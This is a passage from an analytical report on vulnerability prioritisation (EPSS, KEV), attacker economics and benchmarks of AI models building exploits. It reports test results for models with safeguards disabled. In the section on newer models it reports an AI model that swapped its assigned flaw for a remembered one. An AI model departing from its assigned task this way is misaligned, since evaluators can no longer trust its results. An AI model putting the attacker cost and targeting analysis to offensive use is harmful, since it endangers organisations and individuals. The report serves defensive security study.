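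Attackers often keep trying to exploit the same vulnerabilities. In the data behind version 3, attackers had tried to exploit 12,243 CVEs at some time between July 2016 and December 2022, and they tried almost 8,000 of them in December 2022 alone.

Mell and Spring nevertheless call LEV a lower bound. They argue that past attacks make new ones more likely, so EPSS, which ignores past attacks, scores too low. This is true of flaws that attackers have already used. But the calculation needs the chance of an attack on a flaw that attackers have not used before, and EPSS scores those flaws too high for the same reason. LEV is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Applied to the whole catalogue, it implied that attackers had used 14.6% of CVEs, more than double the 6.4% in the version 3 data, although Mell and Spring warn that the older scores behind the 14.6% estimate contain more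 errors. They also say that LEV may wrongly assume independence and that its margin of error is unknown.

### EPSS against lists of exploited flaws

Mell and Spring also tested their metric against CISA's KEV list. Even when they flagged every CVE with an LEV above 10%, they caught less than 60% of the list. This is a poor result for a metric that probably overestimates the chance of exploitation. But it doesn't prove the underlying scores are wrong, because 200,000 flaws with a 0.2% chance each would still include about 400 exploited ones, and no threshold could separate those from the rest.

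EPSS's own developers ran the opposite test, and the KEV list did even worse at predicting attempts. It contained only 5.9% of the flaws that sensors recorded attackers trying to exploit in December 2022, and 47% of its entries drew no observed attempt that month. EPSS and CISA evidently track different things. A flaw needs only one past use to qualify for the KEV list, while the sensors behind EPSS mostly detect mass attempts from the internet, many of them against old flaws.

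The flaws on CISA's list with low EPSS scores often require access to the machine or existing privileges, according to Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* An intruder would use such a flaw after getting in, which makes its use hard to detect from the edge of a network. So EPSS is more informative about initial access than about what an intruder does next.

A combined filter has better reported results. VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos exposed a hard truth* recommends patching KEV entries within hours and anything with an EPSS score of at least 0.088 within a day, with CVSS as a third layer. It reports that this catches 85.6% of exploited flaws and cuts urgent work by about 95%. Part of that recall is automatic, because the first layer is a list of exploited flaws. The 0.088 threshold is also the one at which EPSS version 3 reached 82% recall in 2022, and it may not give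 the same recall two versions later.

### What a score leaves out

A threat modeller can't use an EPSS score as the probability of a breach. EPSS covers only published CVEs, which excludes zero-days, stolen passwords and most configuration mistakes. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that it also doesn't estimate damage or account for a particular organisation's defences. An alternative scheme called SSVC uses information about exposure to reach a decision about what to do, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), but somebody has to supply that information.

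The probability also covers exploitation attempts anywhere in the world. FIRST suggests combining scores to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of the flaws on a laptop. For 100 flaws at 1% each, again assuming independence, the combined probability is 63%. But that is the chance that a sensor somewhere will record an attempt against at least one of those flaws, which could easily happen without anyone attacking the laptop. In a critique, CERT/CC accepts that EPSS produces probabilities but argues that they mean little without a correctly specified event and timeframe.

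EPSS also shares the blind spots of the KEV lists. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their partners' detectors are less suited to industrial equipment, cars and medical devices, so a low score for a flaw in one of these may only mean that few sensors would detect an attack.

### Anthropic's advice and its critics

In April 2026 Anthropic published guidance for defenders who expected AI to bring many more attacks and vulnerability reports. It advised them to patch everything on CISA's KEV list first and then every CVE above a chosen EPSS threshold, which would leave "a manageable queue". O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate* welcomed this as recognition that vulnerability backlogs have become too large to work through by hand.

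Others objected that EPSS relies on lagging data and is already obsolete, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*. "Obsolete" is too strong for a model that far outperforms severity scores, but the complaint about lag has some merit. Mell and Spring observed that EPSS scores typically start near zero, rise to a peak and then decline. The WordPress flaw in their example scored 0.00 for its first three windows. A defender who waits for the score to rise will respond too late to many of the flaws that attackers exploit within a month of publication, especially if AI shortens the time from patch to exploit.

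The people who build EPSS had a different reservation. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* endorses the advice but points out that the model has no information about which systems a company runs, which of them outsiders can reach and which matter most. This gap is real, although Empirical Security has an interest in stressing it because it sells models that add this information.

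Like FIRST, Anthropic didn't set a threshold. In FIRST's 2023 data, a threshold of 50% gave a precision of around 85% but a recall of only about 45%. The right threshold depends on how many patches an organisation can install and how harmful it would be to miss one.

### If exploits become cheap

In version 3, published exploit code contributed more to the scores than any other group of features. That makes sense if attackers are short of skilled labour, because published code saves them the work of writing an exploit. If AI can build exploits cheaply (a later section covers tests of this), the presence of public code will predict exploitation less well.

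EPSS could then score a flaw too low if attackers privately build an exploit for it and no public code exists. Researchers might also use AI to publish exploits for thousands of flaws that nobody wants to attack, which EPSS would score too high. Version 5 is better at recognizing exploit code that signals real risk, which may help with the second problem, but it can't detect code that attackers keep to themselves.

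Widespread use of EPSS could make the first problem worse. If most defenders follow Anthropic's advice, low-scoring flaws will stay unpatched the longest, which makes them attractive to anyone who can exploit them with little effort. Jacobs and colleagues said in both the 2019 and 2023 papers that attackers might adapt, but in 2023 they knew of no evidence that this was happening.

The change should show up in calibration, particularly among low-scoring flaws without public exploit code. Suppose that 100,000 such CVEs have an average score of 0.2%, so that about 200 should draw attempts in the next month. If 600 do, the scores are a third of what they should be. An overall measure could easily miss this. The developers reported a Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) of 0.0162 for version 3, and tripling the number of attacks in this example would raise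 the group's Brier score by only about 0.004. A better test compares forecast and observed attacks separately for each range of scores, using the same sensors throughout because new ones would raise the count by themselves, as they did for OpenEMR.

Retraining would correct part of the error. FIRST planned to retrain at least twice a year, but version 4 came two years after version 3, and version 5 took another 15 months. Version 3's accuracy had slipped slightly by the time version 4 came out. Even prompt retraining would lag, because a model trained on 12 months of data and built three months after a sudden change would still draw three-quarters of its examples from before the change. Empirical Security (2026) said that it trained version 5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind", but it could only train on attacks that had already happened.

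A shorter training period would help the model adapt. When Jacobs and colleagues tried periods from six months to three years, none did dramatically better than the others, so a shorter period might reduce accuracy only slightly. But retraining could make the probabilities right on average again without restoring the accuracy of the ranking. If attackers no longer care whether an exploit already exists, forecasters will need better data on what does matter to attackers, such as how many reachable machines run the software. EPSS has only rough proxies for that number, such as the vendor's name.

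## Why do attackers leave most flaws unused?

About 4,000 new flaws were rated "critical" in 2025, and CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of exploited ones. Attackers may not need more flaws because the ones they already know, along with other tricks, get them what they want. Or they might use many more if they had enough skilled people to build exploits and run intrusions.

Both explanations fit the first half of 2026, when the number of new CVEs grew by 45% but the number exploited within a month stayed flat. Attackers may ignore new flaws because they already have enough, or they may be unable to use them because their exploit writers are all busy. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when AI takes over the work that follows discovery.

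| Task that AI makes cheap | If attackers have enough flaws | If attackers lack labour |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Few extra attacks | Few extra attacks until exploit writers catch up |
| Building exploits | Attackers swap some old exploits for new ones | Attackers use many more flaws |
| Running intrusions | Attackers reach the same goals with less effort | Attackers hit many more victims, including small ones |

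### The case that attackers have enough

In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that attackers start from a goal and take the easiest route to it. Most can use phishing, known CVEs or credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on other sites), so they don't need a machine that finds new flaws. Saxe points out that convincing AI chat, voice and video tools became almost free without causing the surge in fraud that many people predicted. Using a new exploit on real targets takes more skill and equipment than expanding a phishing business, so he expects attackers to adopt new exploits even more slowly.

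One of Saxe's readers disputed the part about fraud, citing FBI figures in which reported losses from internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, an average of 38% a year. But the reader also described the growth as fairly consistent since 2020, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of 2022, so the figures are weak evidence that AI caused the increase.

Records of how attackers gain access favour Saxe's view. According to The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don't Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026), one confidence trick, ClickFix, accounted for 47% of the attacks in Microsoft's notifications. The security company Bitdefender found that attackers used tools already built into the victim's system in 84% of the high-severity incidents it examined.

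Exploit code doesn't seem to be scarce either. According to GovEvents, VulnCheck tracked exploits for 10,480 CVEs in its report on 2025 but added only 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones. Much of that code probably only demonstrates a flaw on a test machine. Still, in the data behind the first EPSS model, attackers ignored most flaws that had a ready-made exploit.

The labour side can reply that criminals' current habits reflect how much work each method takes. If phishing takes an afternoon and a new exploit takes a month, criminals will choose phishing whether or not they have all the victims they want. The security vendor Root Evidence partly concedes this in *Mythos Preview vs VM Reality*. It rates the impact of Mythos-like AI as low on five of nine steps in a criminal campaign and medium on the other four, because criminals already have plenty of working exploits. But it reports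 that criminals have more targets than they can process, and that a typical campaign takes one to three days. If so, a tool that cut those days to hours would let them attack more people with the exploits they already have.

### The work-averse attacker

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes attackers' habit of reusing exploits with a mathematical model. The modeled attacker targets huge numbers of ordinary machines, spends a large sum once to build an exploit, and spends almost nothing to keep it working. The attacker earns less from the exploit as owners install patches, but builds a replacement only when the extra income would justify spending the large sum again.

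The extra income depends on how many machines the new exploit adds. Suppose that it opens *M* machines the attacker couldn't reach before, and that each brings in *r* dollars a month. Owners patch at a rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at a rate δ. Under the model's assumptions, the added machines are worth

*rM* / (λ + δ)

Allodi and colleagues cite a finding that owners can take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. At exactly six months, the patching rate λ is about 0.38 per month. If an exploit added 100,000 machines, and each earned the attacker a hypothetical 50 cents a month until it was patched, they would bring in about $130,000 in total before discounting. An attacker who spent more than that on the exploit would lose money.

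A second flaw in the same version of a program usually gives an attacker no additional machines, because the first exploit already works on all of them. *M* is then zero, so the second exploit has no value. This alone could explain why many flaws go unused. If one version of a program has 50 known flaws, a mass attacker may find only one worth using.

To test the model, the researchers used antivirus records that Symantec had collected from more than a million machines over up to three years. For pairs of attacks on similar machines, they checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first. Repeats were the most common pattern in every category of software. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs involved the same exploit. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted about two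 years before another replaced it.

The main exception was a pair of flaws in the Internet Explorer 7 browser. Attackers used both, although the model predicts that they would use only one. The researchers found that the published exploit code for one was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to build.

That exception matters for AI because, if all exploits became that easy to obtain, the model's attacker would become the all-powerful one of traditional security thinking, who may use any flaw at any time. The model therefore supports Saxe's account of the present but gives a reason to doubt that it will hold once AI can write exploits. Even then, an exploit that reaches no new machines would add no victims unless defenders blocked the one already in use, so AI could raise the number of exploited flaws far more than the number of people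 harmed.

The data have obvious weaknesses. The researchers collected them in 2013, mostly saw attacks on Symantec's customers, and could not tell one attacker from another. Some old malware also keeps spreading without any further decision by an attacker, which makes attackers seem more reluctant to replace old exploits than they are. The model's variables explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

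Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge another possible explanation, that only a handful of people can write working exploits and they are busy. They doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets. But to rule it out, researchers would have to identify the exploit writers and watch them work, which is hard or impossible.

### The case that attackers lack labour

Finding flaws has long been slow, manual work for experts, and writing a sophisticated exploit can also take a lot of labour, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. This could explain why 4,000 critical flaws led to only 240 additions to CISA's list. If labour were the only limit, AI could let attackers use nearly all of the 4,000.

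However, the ratio is a poor measure of the shortage. Many critical flaws are in programs that hardly anybody runs. Others are in the same version of the same program, so an attacker who can use one gains nothing from a second. CISA's list is also short compared with VulnCheck's, and it includes flaws that are old or not critical. A fairer comparison would count only the critical flaws that give attackers access to machines they want and can't already reach.

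*The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* provides better evidence from the Golden Gate Institute's expert panel. One panellist said that when an attractive, cheap exploit appears, ransomware gangs all start using it immediately and attacks spike. A couple of weeks later, the gangs have "used up" the vulnerable victims and wait for the next exploit.

This account contradicts the simplest version of Saxe's argument, at least for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), because another good flaw would not cause a spike if gangs already had all the flaws they needed. It also counts against the view that the shortage is of people to run intrusions, since the gangs apparently had enough staff to get through the victims in two weeks. They seem to have lacked cheap, reliable exploits for widely used software. However, this is one person's recollection, and some of the lull may come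 from owners installing the patch.

The main constraint may differ between attackers. Another panellist thought that spies and other state attackers mainly lack intelligence about their targets, while ransomware groups more often lack technical capability. Saxe wants forecasters to ask which groups AI would unblock and how much more those groups would then do. *Given Enough Agents, All Bugs Become Shallow*, on the security blog Embrace The Red, predicts some increase in the number of attackers, but not in proportion to the number of new zero-days.

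Individual cases of AI use rarely show which explanation is right. Box's *Moving at machine speed* describes an attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to find openings and build exploits for about 20 unpatched CVEs. The case fits both Saxe's view, because the attacker needed no zero-day, and the labour explanation, because somebody or something still had to do the work.

### Choosing whom to attack

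Attackers choose which people and organisations to target, as well as which flaws to use. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has long argued that most people escape attack because nobody finds it worthwhile to attack them, not because their defences are good. There are too few attackers to target everyone. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014), he calculated that even with two million attackers, there would be 1,000 internet users for each one.

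Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) divides attacks by how their costs grow. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs barely more when the number of targets doubles. The cost of a non-scalable attack, such as a scam tailored to one person, grows in proportion to the number of targets. By the paper's figures, $2,800 pays for either 350 million spam emails or an hour of effort on each of 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, the targeted attacker must make about 900,000 times as much per person targeted.

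*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that putting effort into individual targets is profitable only if a few people are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can identify them. Wealth meets the first condition because fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so a targeted attacker ignores almost everyone.

Profitable targets, like cases of a rare disease, are hard to identify because they are so uncommon. Suppose one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker must succeed in one of every 20 attempts to break even. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among others. For comparison, Herley notes that a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

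Cheaper attempts make the sign much less important. If AI cut the cost of an attempt by 99%, the attacker could break even with one success in 2,000, and a sign only five times as common among profitable targets as among others would be enough. AI could also look for better signs. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This occasionally gets an attacker into a bank account, but finding a million dogs' names used to cost far more than the accounts were worth. An AI agent that reads public profiles might find them cheaply enough to make the attack profitable.

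Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make a similar argument about attackers who want money. They write that an attacker can currently put much effort into one rich victim or use the same crude attack on millions of people, but can almost never do both. Language models could make tailored attacks cheap enough to aim at everyone. The researchers tested part of this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Searching the emails for passwords and similar secrets cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, or 40 to 67 cents per employee.

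Carlini and colleagues use the same logic to explain why attackers neglect obscure software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to build than one for a program with ten million, but it isn't 1,000 times cheaper. If AI removes most of the cost of building exploits, the small program may become worth attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes the danger to organisations that have spent little on security because they assumed nobody would bother to attack them.

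### What an exploit costs and what each victim costs

An attacker pays for an exploit once but pays for every attempt, in staff time, computing and the risk of getting caught. An attempt is worth making if the chance of success times the victim's value to the attacker exceeds its cost:

*pV* > *c*

In an invented example, an attacker already has an exploit that can reach 1,000 organisations and succeeds 10% of the time. A successful attack would yield $1 million from each of ten organisations, $50,000 from each of another 90, and $2,000 from each of the remaining 900. An attempt is therefore worth, on average, $100,000, $5,000 or $200, depending on the victim.

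| Cost per attempt | Organisations worth attacking | Expected victims | Expected takings | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 10 | $1,450,000 | $1,350,000 |
| $100 | 1,000 | 100 | $1,630,000 | $1,530,000 |

Cutting the cost from $10,000 to $100 produces a hundred times as many victims but only 63% more money, because nearly all of the new victims are small. The change would therefore look moderate in a threat model that tracks money but catastrophic in one that counts victims. The amount an attacker collects also doesn't measure what victims lose. A clinic that pays $2,000 to recover its files may lose far more in cancelled appointments.

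The example so far has assumed that the exploit is free. If it costs $1 million to build, an attacker who pays $10,000 per attempt won't build it, because the expected profit before that cost is only $900,000. At $1,000 per attempt, the attacker can expect a profit of $350,000 after paying for the exploit. AI that makes intrusions cheaper can therefore make it profitable to use flaws that attackers now ignore, even if exploits cost as much to build as before.

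If AI instead made the exploit free and left attempts at $10,000, the attacker would go after the ten richest organisations and still leave the other 990 alone. Cheap exploits mostly increase the number of flaws that attackers use, while cheap attempts increase the number of victims per flaw. (A later section covers what AI-built exploits cost in tests.)

The example also assumes that the attacker can tell the organisations apart. If they all look the same, an attempt is worth $1,630 on average. The attacker gives up if each attempt costs $10,000, but targets all 1,000 organisations if it costs $1,000. In the second case, better information would limit the attacks to the 100 organisations worth attacking. AI that helps criminals choose victims could therefore spare some small organisations, at least until attempts become cheap enough to make attacking them profitable too.

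A shortage of labour can also leave profitable targets unattacked. Suppose that each attempt costs $1,000 but the gang has time for only ten a month. It will start with the ten richest organisations, and for the first month the 90 middling ones will seem not worth attacking, even though they would be profitable. If new flaws keep exposing other rich organisations, the gang may never get to the middling ones. It would attack them next if AI allowed it to make more attempts.

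### Limits that tighten as attacks increase

Even attackers with cheap exploits and plenty of labour face what the Golden Gate Institute calls rate-limiting steps, which get harder with repetition. In a scam aimed at one company's staff, for example, the first few employees are easy to identify and write to convincingly, but good targets soon run out, and automating the writing then helps little.

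Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* applies this to phishing. The institute expects AI agents to increase personalised scams against large numbers of people, because AI can replace the labour of finding targets and keeping up conversations. It is less sure about scams aimed at a few rich individuals, because AI doesn't increase the number of such targets.

People's reactions also limit attackers. With each attempt, the victim may notice the attack, report it and help others block the same method. If every use of a zero-day has a 2% chance of exposing it, the attacker can expect about 50 uses before defenders learn of it. If AI makes attempts ten times faster, the attacker still gets about 50 uses, but finishes them in a tenth of the time and then needs another flaw. Saxe may be right that most attackers have enough flaws for now, but whether they have enough depends on how quickly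 they use them up.

Retaliation can also deter attackers. The institute notes that a ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate hit a children's hospital, presumably because the gang feared the attention. States hold back partly because they are vulnerable to the same kinds of attack. Such reactions depend on how many attacks people notice and how outrageous those attacks are. For the same number of victims, AI that raised an attacker's success rate would provoke less reaction than AI that multiplied the number of attempts.

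Fear of retaliation restrains some attackers less than others, and the institute worries that AI could give serious capabilities to people who don't care about the consequences. It also warns that defenders react slowly. A company has to test a patch before installing it everywhere, while a criminal can try an unreliable tool on strangers and keep whatever works. A sudden jump in attacker capability could do a lot of damage before any of these responses takes effect.

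### How to tell the explanations apart

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to count victims across all attack methods, because a rise in the number of exploited flaws might only mean that attackers are replacing old methods with new ones. If intrusions through software flaws rise while those through phishing and stolen passwords fall by the same amount, attackers already had enough ways in and are switching to one that takes less work. If AI makes exploits easier to develop and the total number of victims rises too, a shortage of labour was probably holding attackers back.

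The work-averse model predicts that attackers rarely use a second flaw in the same version of a program, and Carlini and colleagues explain why attackers neglect software with few users. If either habit fades as AI makes exploits easier to build, the effort of building them was the reason for it. The first habit would be easier to check, since Allodi and colleagues have already measured it.

Underground markets might give an earlier signal. When AI lowers the cost of writing exploits, their price should fall under either explanation. Sales will rise sharply if buyers had been going without, but hardly at all if they already had what they needed. If AI also makes intrusions cheaper to carry out, gangs would have the capacity for more of them and would want more footholds, which would push up the price of access to hacked companies. They would also use that access sooner after breaking in,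 and their typical victim would be smaller.

The evidence from 2026 slightly favours a labour shortage as the explanation. Google's count of exploited N-days nearly tripled, and its analysts suspected that attackers were using AI to turn published fixes into exploits. Markovic's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that Microsoft sees AI speeding up everything from the discovery of flaws to autonomous intrusions. Research released around the Black Hat security conference in August found that AI was making familiar attacks faster and larger in scale without replacing them, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). This is what we would expect if attackers had been short of labour and AI was easing the shortage. But we would see the same pattern if attackers were content with their current results and used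 AI only to save effort, so data on the number of victims is needed to distinguish the two explanations.

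## Can AI turn flaws into exploits that work reliably?

If attackers leave flaws unused because they lack skilled exploit writers, AI that writes exploits could end the shortage. In tests during 2026, the best models turned many known flaws into working exploits within hours, in one study for about $2,000 each. But most of those exploits only had to work on a machine the testers had prepared. Attackers need exploits that work on other people's machines, which is harder, and few of the tests measured that.

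### From a crash to a dependable exploit

Headlines about AI and exploits often fail to distinguish between four achievements. The easiest is triggering a flaw, which means making the program run the faulty code and misbehave, typically by crashing. Demonstrating the flaw takes more understanding, because the researcher has to cause the misbehaviour on demand and show that this flaw is responsible, for instance by crashing the unpatched version but not the patched one. A full exploit gives the attacker something useful, such as the ability to run their own programs on the machine. A reliable exploit does that on most of the machines the attacker encounters.

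Specialists call a demonstration a "proof of concept", but many also use the term for any published exploit code, which adds to the confusion.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get along this path. It gave each model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, along with the patches, and left V8's usual protections on. The eight publicly available models routinely triggered the flaws, but only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gained full control, on a single flaw and only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, gained full control on 18 of the 41 in the main test.

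### Why reliability is harder

A program can behave differently on different machines because their owners use different versions, settings and protections. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new version or setting can change the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) so much that an exploit has to be tailored to each build.

Failure also has worse consequences outside a laboratory. It may crash the target or raise an alarm, while a model in a test can usually reset the machine and try again. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a real attacker may get only one attempt, so stability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell.

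Suppose an exploit for the dentists' booking program works 90% of the time on the version it was written for. Of 1,000 practices, 40% run that version, and half of those have a protection that blocks the exploit. The exploit will work on 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18% of the practices. A gang that will take any victim gets 180, although the 820 failures give defenders many chances to notice the attack. A spy who wants the files of one particular practice, and doesn't know its version or settings, has an 18% chance of success. An unreliable exploit is therefore much more useful for mass crime than for an attack on a chosen target.

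Some flaws, such as the missing password check in the booking program, can usually be exploited the same way on every copy of the software. Most of the laboratory tests instead use memory errors, where an exploit's success can depend on how a particular version arranges its data.

AI can also make exploits more reliable. For one V8 flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the plan Mythos Preview used but dismissed it as too complex, according to Cheng and colleagues.

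### What happened to the 21 Windows flaws

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could build exploits after a patch was released. The test covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel and 18 in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the counterpart of V8. Each model had three tries at each flaw.

Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 Windows flaws, crashing Windows each time, and built full exploits for eight, according to Xiao and colleagues. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* also reported eight exploits. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reported 18, the first in 31 minutes, at less than $2,000 each. It had combined the number and speed of the crashes with the price of the full exploits.

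| Mythos Preview's results | Windows kernel | Firefox's JavaScript engine |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 21 | 18 |
| Flaws triggered on demand | 18 | 14 |
| Time to the first crash | 31 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time to all the crashes | 6 hours | about 3 hours |
| Flaws fully exploited | 8 | 8 |
| Time to all the exploits | 18 hours | about 12 hours |

The 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total, or $120 each. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or almost $2,000 each, so a full exploit cost 16 times as much as a crash.

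A Windows exploit counted if it gave an ordinary user the privileges of SYSTEM, the account that controls the whole machine. The testers rebuilt each exploit and ran it on a fresh copy of Windows, and an AI grader checked that the model had used the assigned flaw and hadn't cheated. A Firefox exploit counted if it read a secret from a file that the engine should have blocked it from reading, and did so only on the unpatched version. The team also removed duplicates. For both programs, one success in three tries was enough.

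None of the 16 exploits would get an attacker into a stranger's computer by itself. To use any of the 21 Windows flaws, an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine running without the rest of the browser. The Windows tests used only Windows Server 2025, set up to crash at the first memory error, so the study doesn't show how often the exploits would work on the mix of machines in a real company.

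It did measure how consistently the models themselves performed. In 50 runs on each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws every time, while two of Anthropic's public models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, each did so for one flaw. With its safeguards turned off, Opus 4.8 also built two full Firefox exploits. None of the public models fully exploited a Windows flaw.

Xiao and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can turn a month's patches into working exploits "in a single afternoon" for a few thousand dollars. Most of the flaws yielded no exploit, the eight Windows exploits took longer than an afternoon and cost $15,700, and experts had built the test environment. Even so, exploit development has become much faster. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis that Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 of 25 N-days had taken a month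 or more to exploit.

The study also casts some doubt on Microsoft's exploitability ratings. Mythos Preview built a full exploit for a flaw whose exploitation Microsoft had rated "unlikely". It also triggered 13 of the 14 flaws, out of 21, for which Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely". By subtraction, it triggered five of the other seven, so a low rating was no sign that a flaw would be hard to trigger. This is weaker evidence against the ratings, because Microsoft was rating exploitation, which takes more than causing a crash. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings, which Microsoft calibrated to human researchers, may have to change. A low rating can still turn out to be right, though, if attackers have no use for the flaw.

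### Protections still stop most of the exploits

Wang and colleagues tested models on a much larger set of 898 known flaws. For each flaw, the models were given an input that triggered it and had two hours to build a full exploit. The researchers first turned off several standard protections, then repeated the successful tasks with them on. The models' own safeguards were off throughout.

| Full exploits | Mythos Preview, protections off | Mythos Preview, protections on | GPT-5.5, protections off | GPT-5.5, protections on |
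|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520 flaws) | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 (185 flaws) | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel (193 flaws) | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total (898 flaws) | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. With them on, Mythos Preview exploited only 5% of the full set of flaws. That probably understates its ability, because some may be impossible to exploit and the model had one try at each. When the researchers extended the time limit to six hours with the protections off, it kept finding more exploits.

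With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of 185 V8 flaws (9%) in ExploitGym and 18 of 41 (44%) in ExploitBench. ExploitBench supplied the patch, which ExploitGym withheld, and allowed three tries. The benchmarks also chose their flaws differently. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the share of new flaws that AI can exploit.

Running GPT-5.5 cost an average of $23 on the tasks it solved, but someone who wants exploits also pays for the failures. Across all 898 tasks, the average was $34.55 and the total was about $31,000, or around $260 for each of the 120 exploits it produced. Only 21 of those exploits still worked against the protections, which raises the cost to almost $1,500 each, not including the repeat runs.

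Cheng and colleagues' May study reported Mythos Preview's results on both benchmarks. The model gained full control on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, counting extra runs in which the software prompted it to manage its time. The researchers also tested it on 12 smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money. People had already exploited flaws in all 12, according to reports from after January 1, 2026. With eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation, for a simulated total of $35 million.

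Smart contracts are close to an ideal target for AI because the live contract is public, so an attacker can test an exploit on an exact copy and doesn't have to handle differences between customers' machines. Success on all 12 is therefore weak evidence that AI can reliably exploit software that thousands of companies have each set up in their own way.

### Newer models and real products

The results from May and June are already out of date. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a perfect score on ExploitBench. Astra received full credit for a flaw if any of five tries gained control. OpenAI warned that the model may have learned about old flaws in training, which could have inflated the score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one that it remembered.

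*Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI built from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra gained control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it found during the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 also matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests.

One of OpenAI's experiments shows how much work it can take to adapt an exploit. Experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no hints. It had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that the test version lacked some of the official release's protections. Adapting the exploit to this one new target took Astra another 12 hours, or about 30% of the total time. But Astra did the work without human expertise, and 12 hours is short by human standards.

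*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found clearer limits in tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the hardest group and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. It took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such an attack. The most worrying result for reliability was a zero-day in a widely deployed database system, which Irregular reproduced across several release lines, including the latest.

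OpenAI says that Astra did defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two evaluators may have used different targets and defined "hardened" differently. Their results could also differ because OpenAI let the model run up to 64 helper agents for more than a day.

Most of these tests measured what a model can do without its usual safeguards, which is much more than an ordinary customer gets. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 built no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it took any action. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no progress on an internal set of attack tasks with its safeguards set to block. Nobody in that test tried to evade the safeguards, which a criminal would do. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic now sells the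 same underlying model as Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to anyone, and as Mythos, which organisations must apply to use.

The main limit on many criminals, then, may now be their lack of access to an unrestricted model. That limit won't last if ThreatDown is right that criminals will soon be able to buy Mythos-class models.

### Exploits outside the laboratory

If AI had made good exploits abundant, some of them should be turning up in public. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's exploit team had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August. That was 87% of the total for 2025, and about 40% faster than the 2025 pace. But quality fell, and the share of new entries that the team accepted from the code-sharing site GitHub dropped from about 51% to 45%. The team most often rejected entries because they contained no exploit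 code, and many of these were AI-written summaries. The next most common reason was AI-generated code that looked like an exploit but didn't work.

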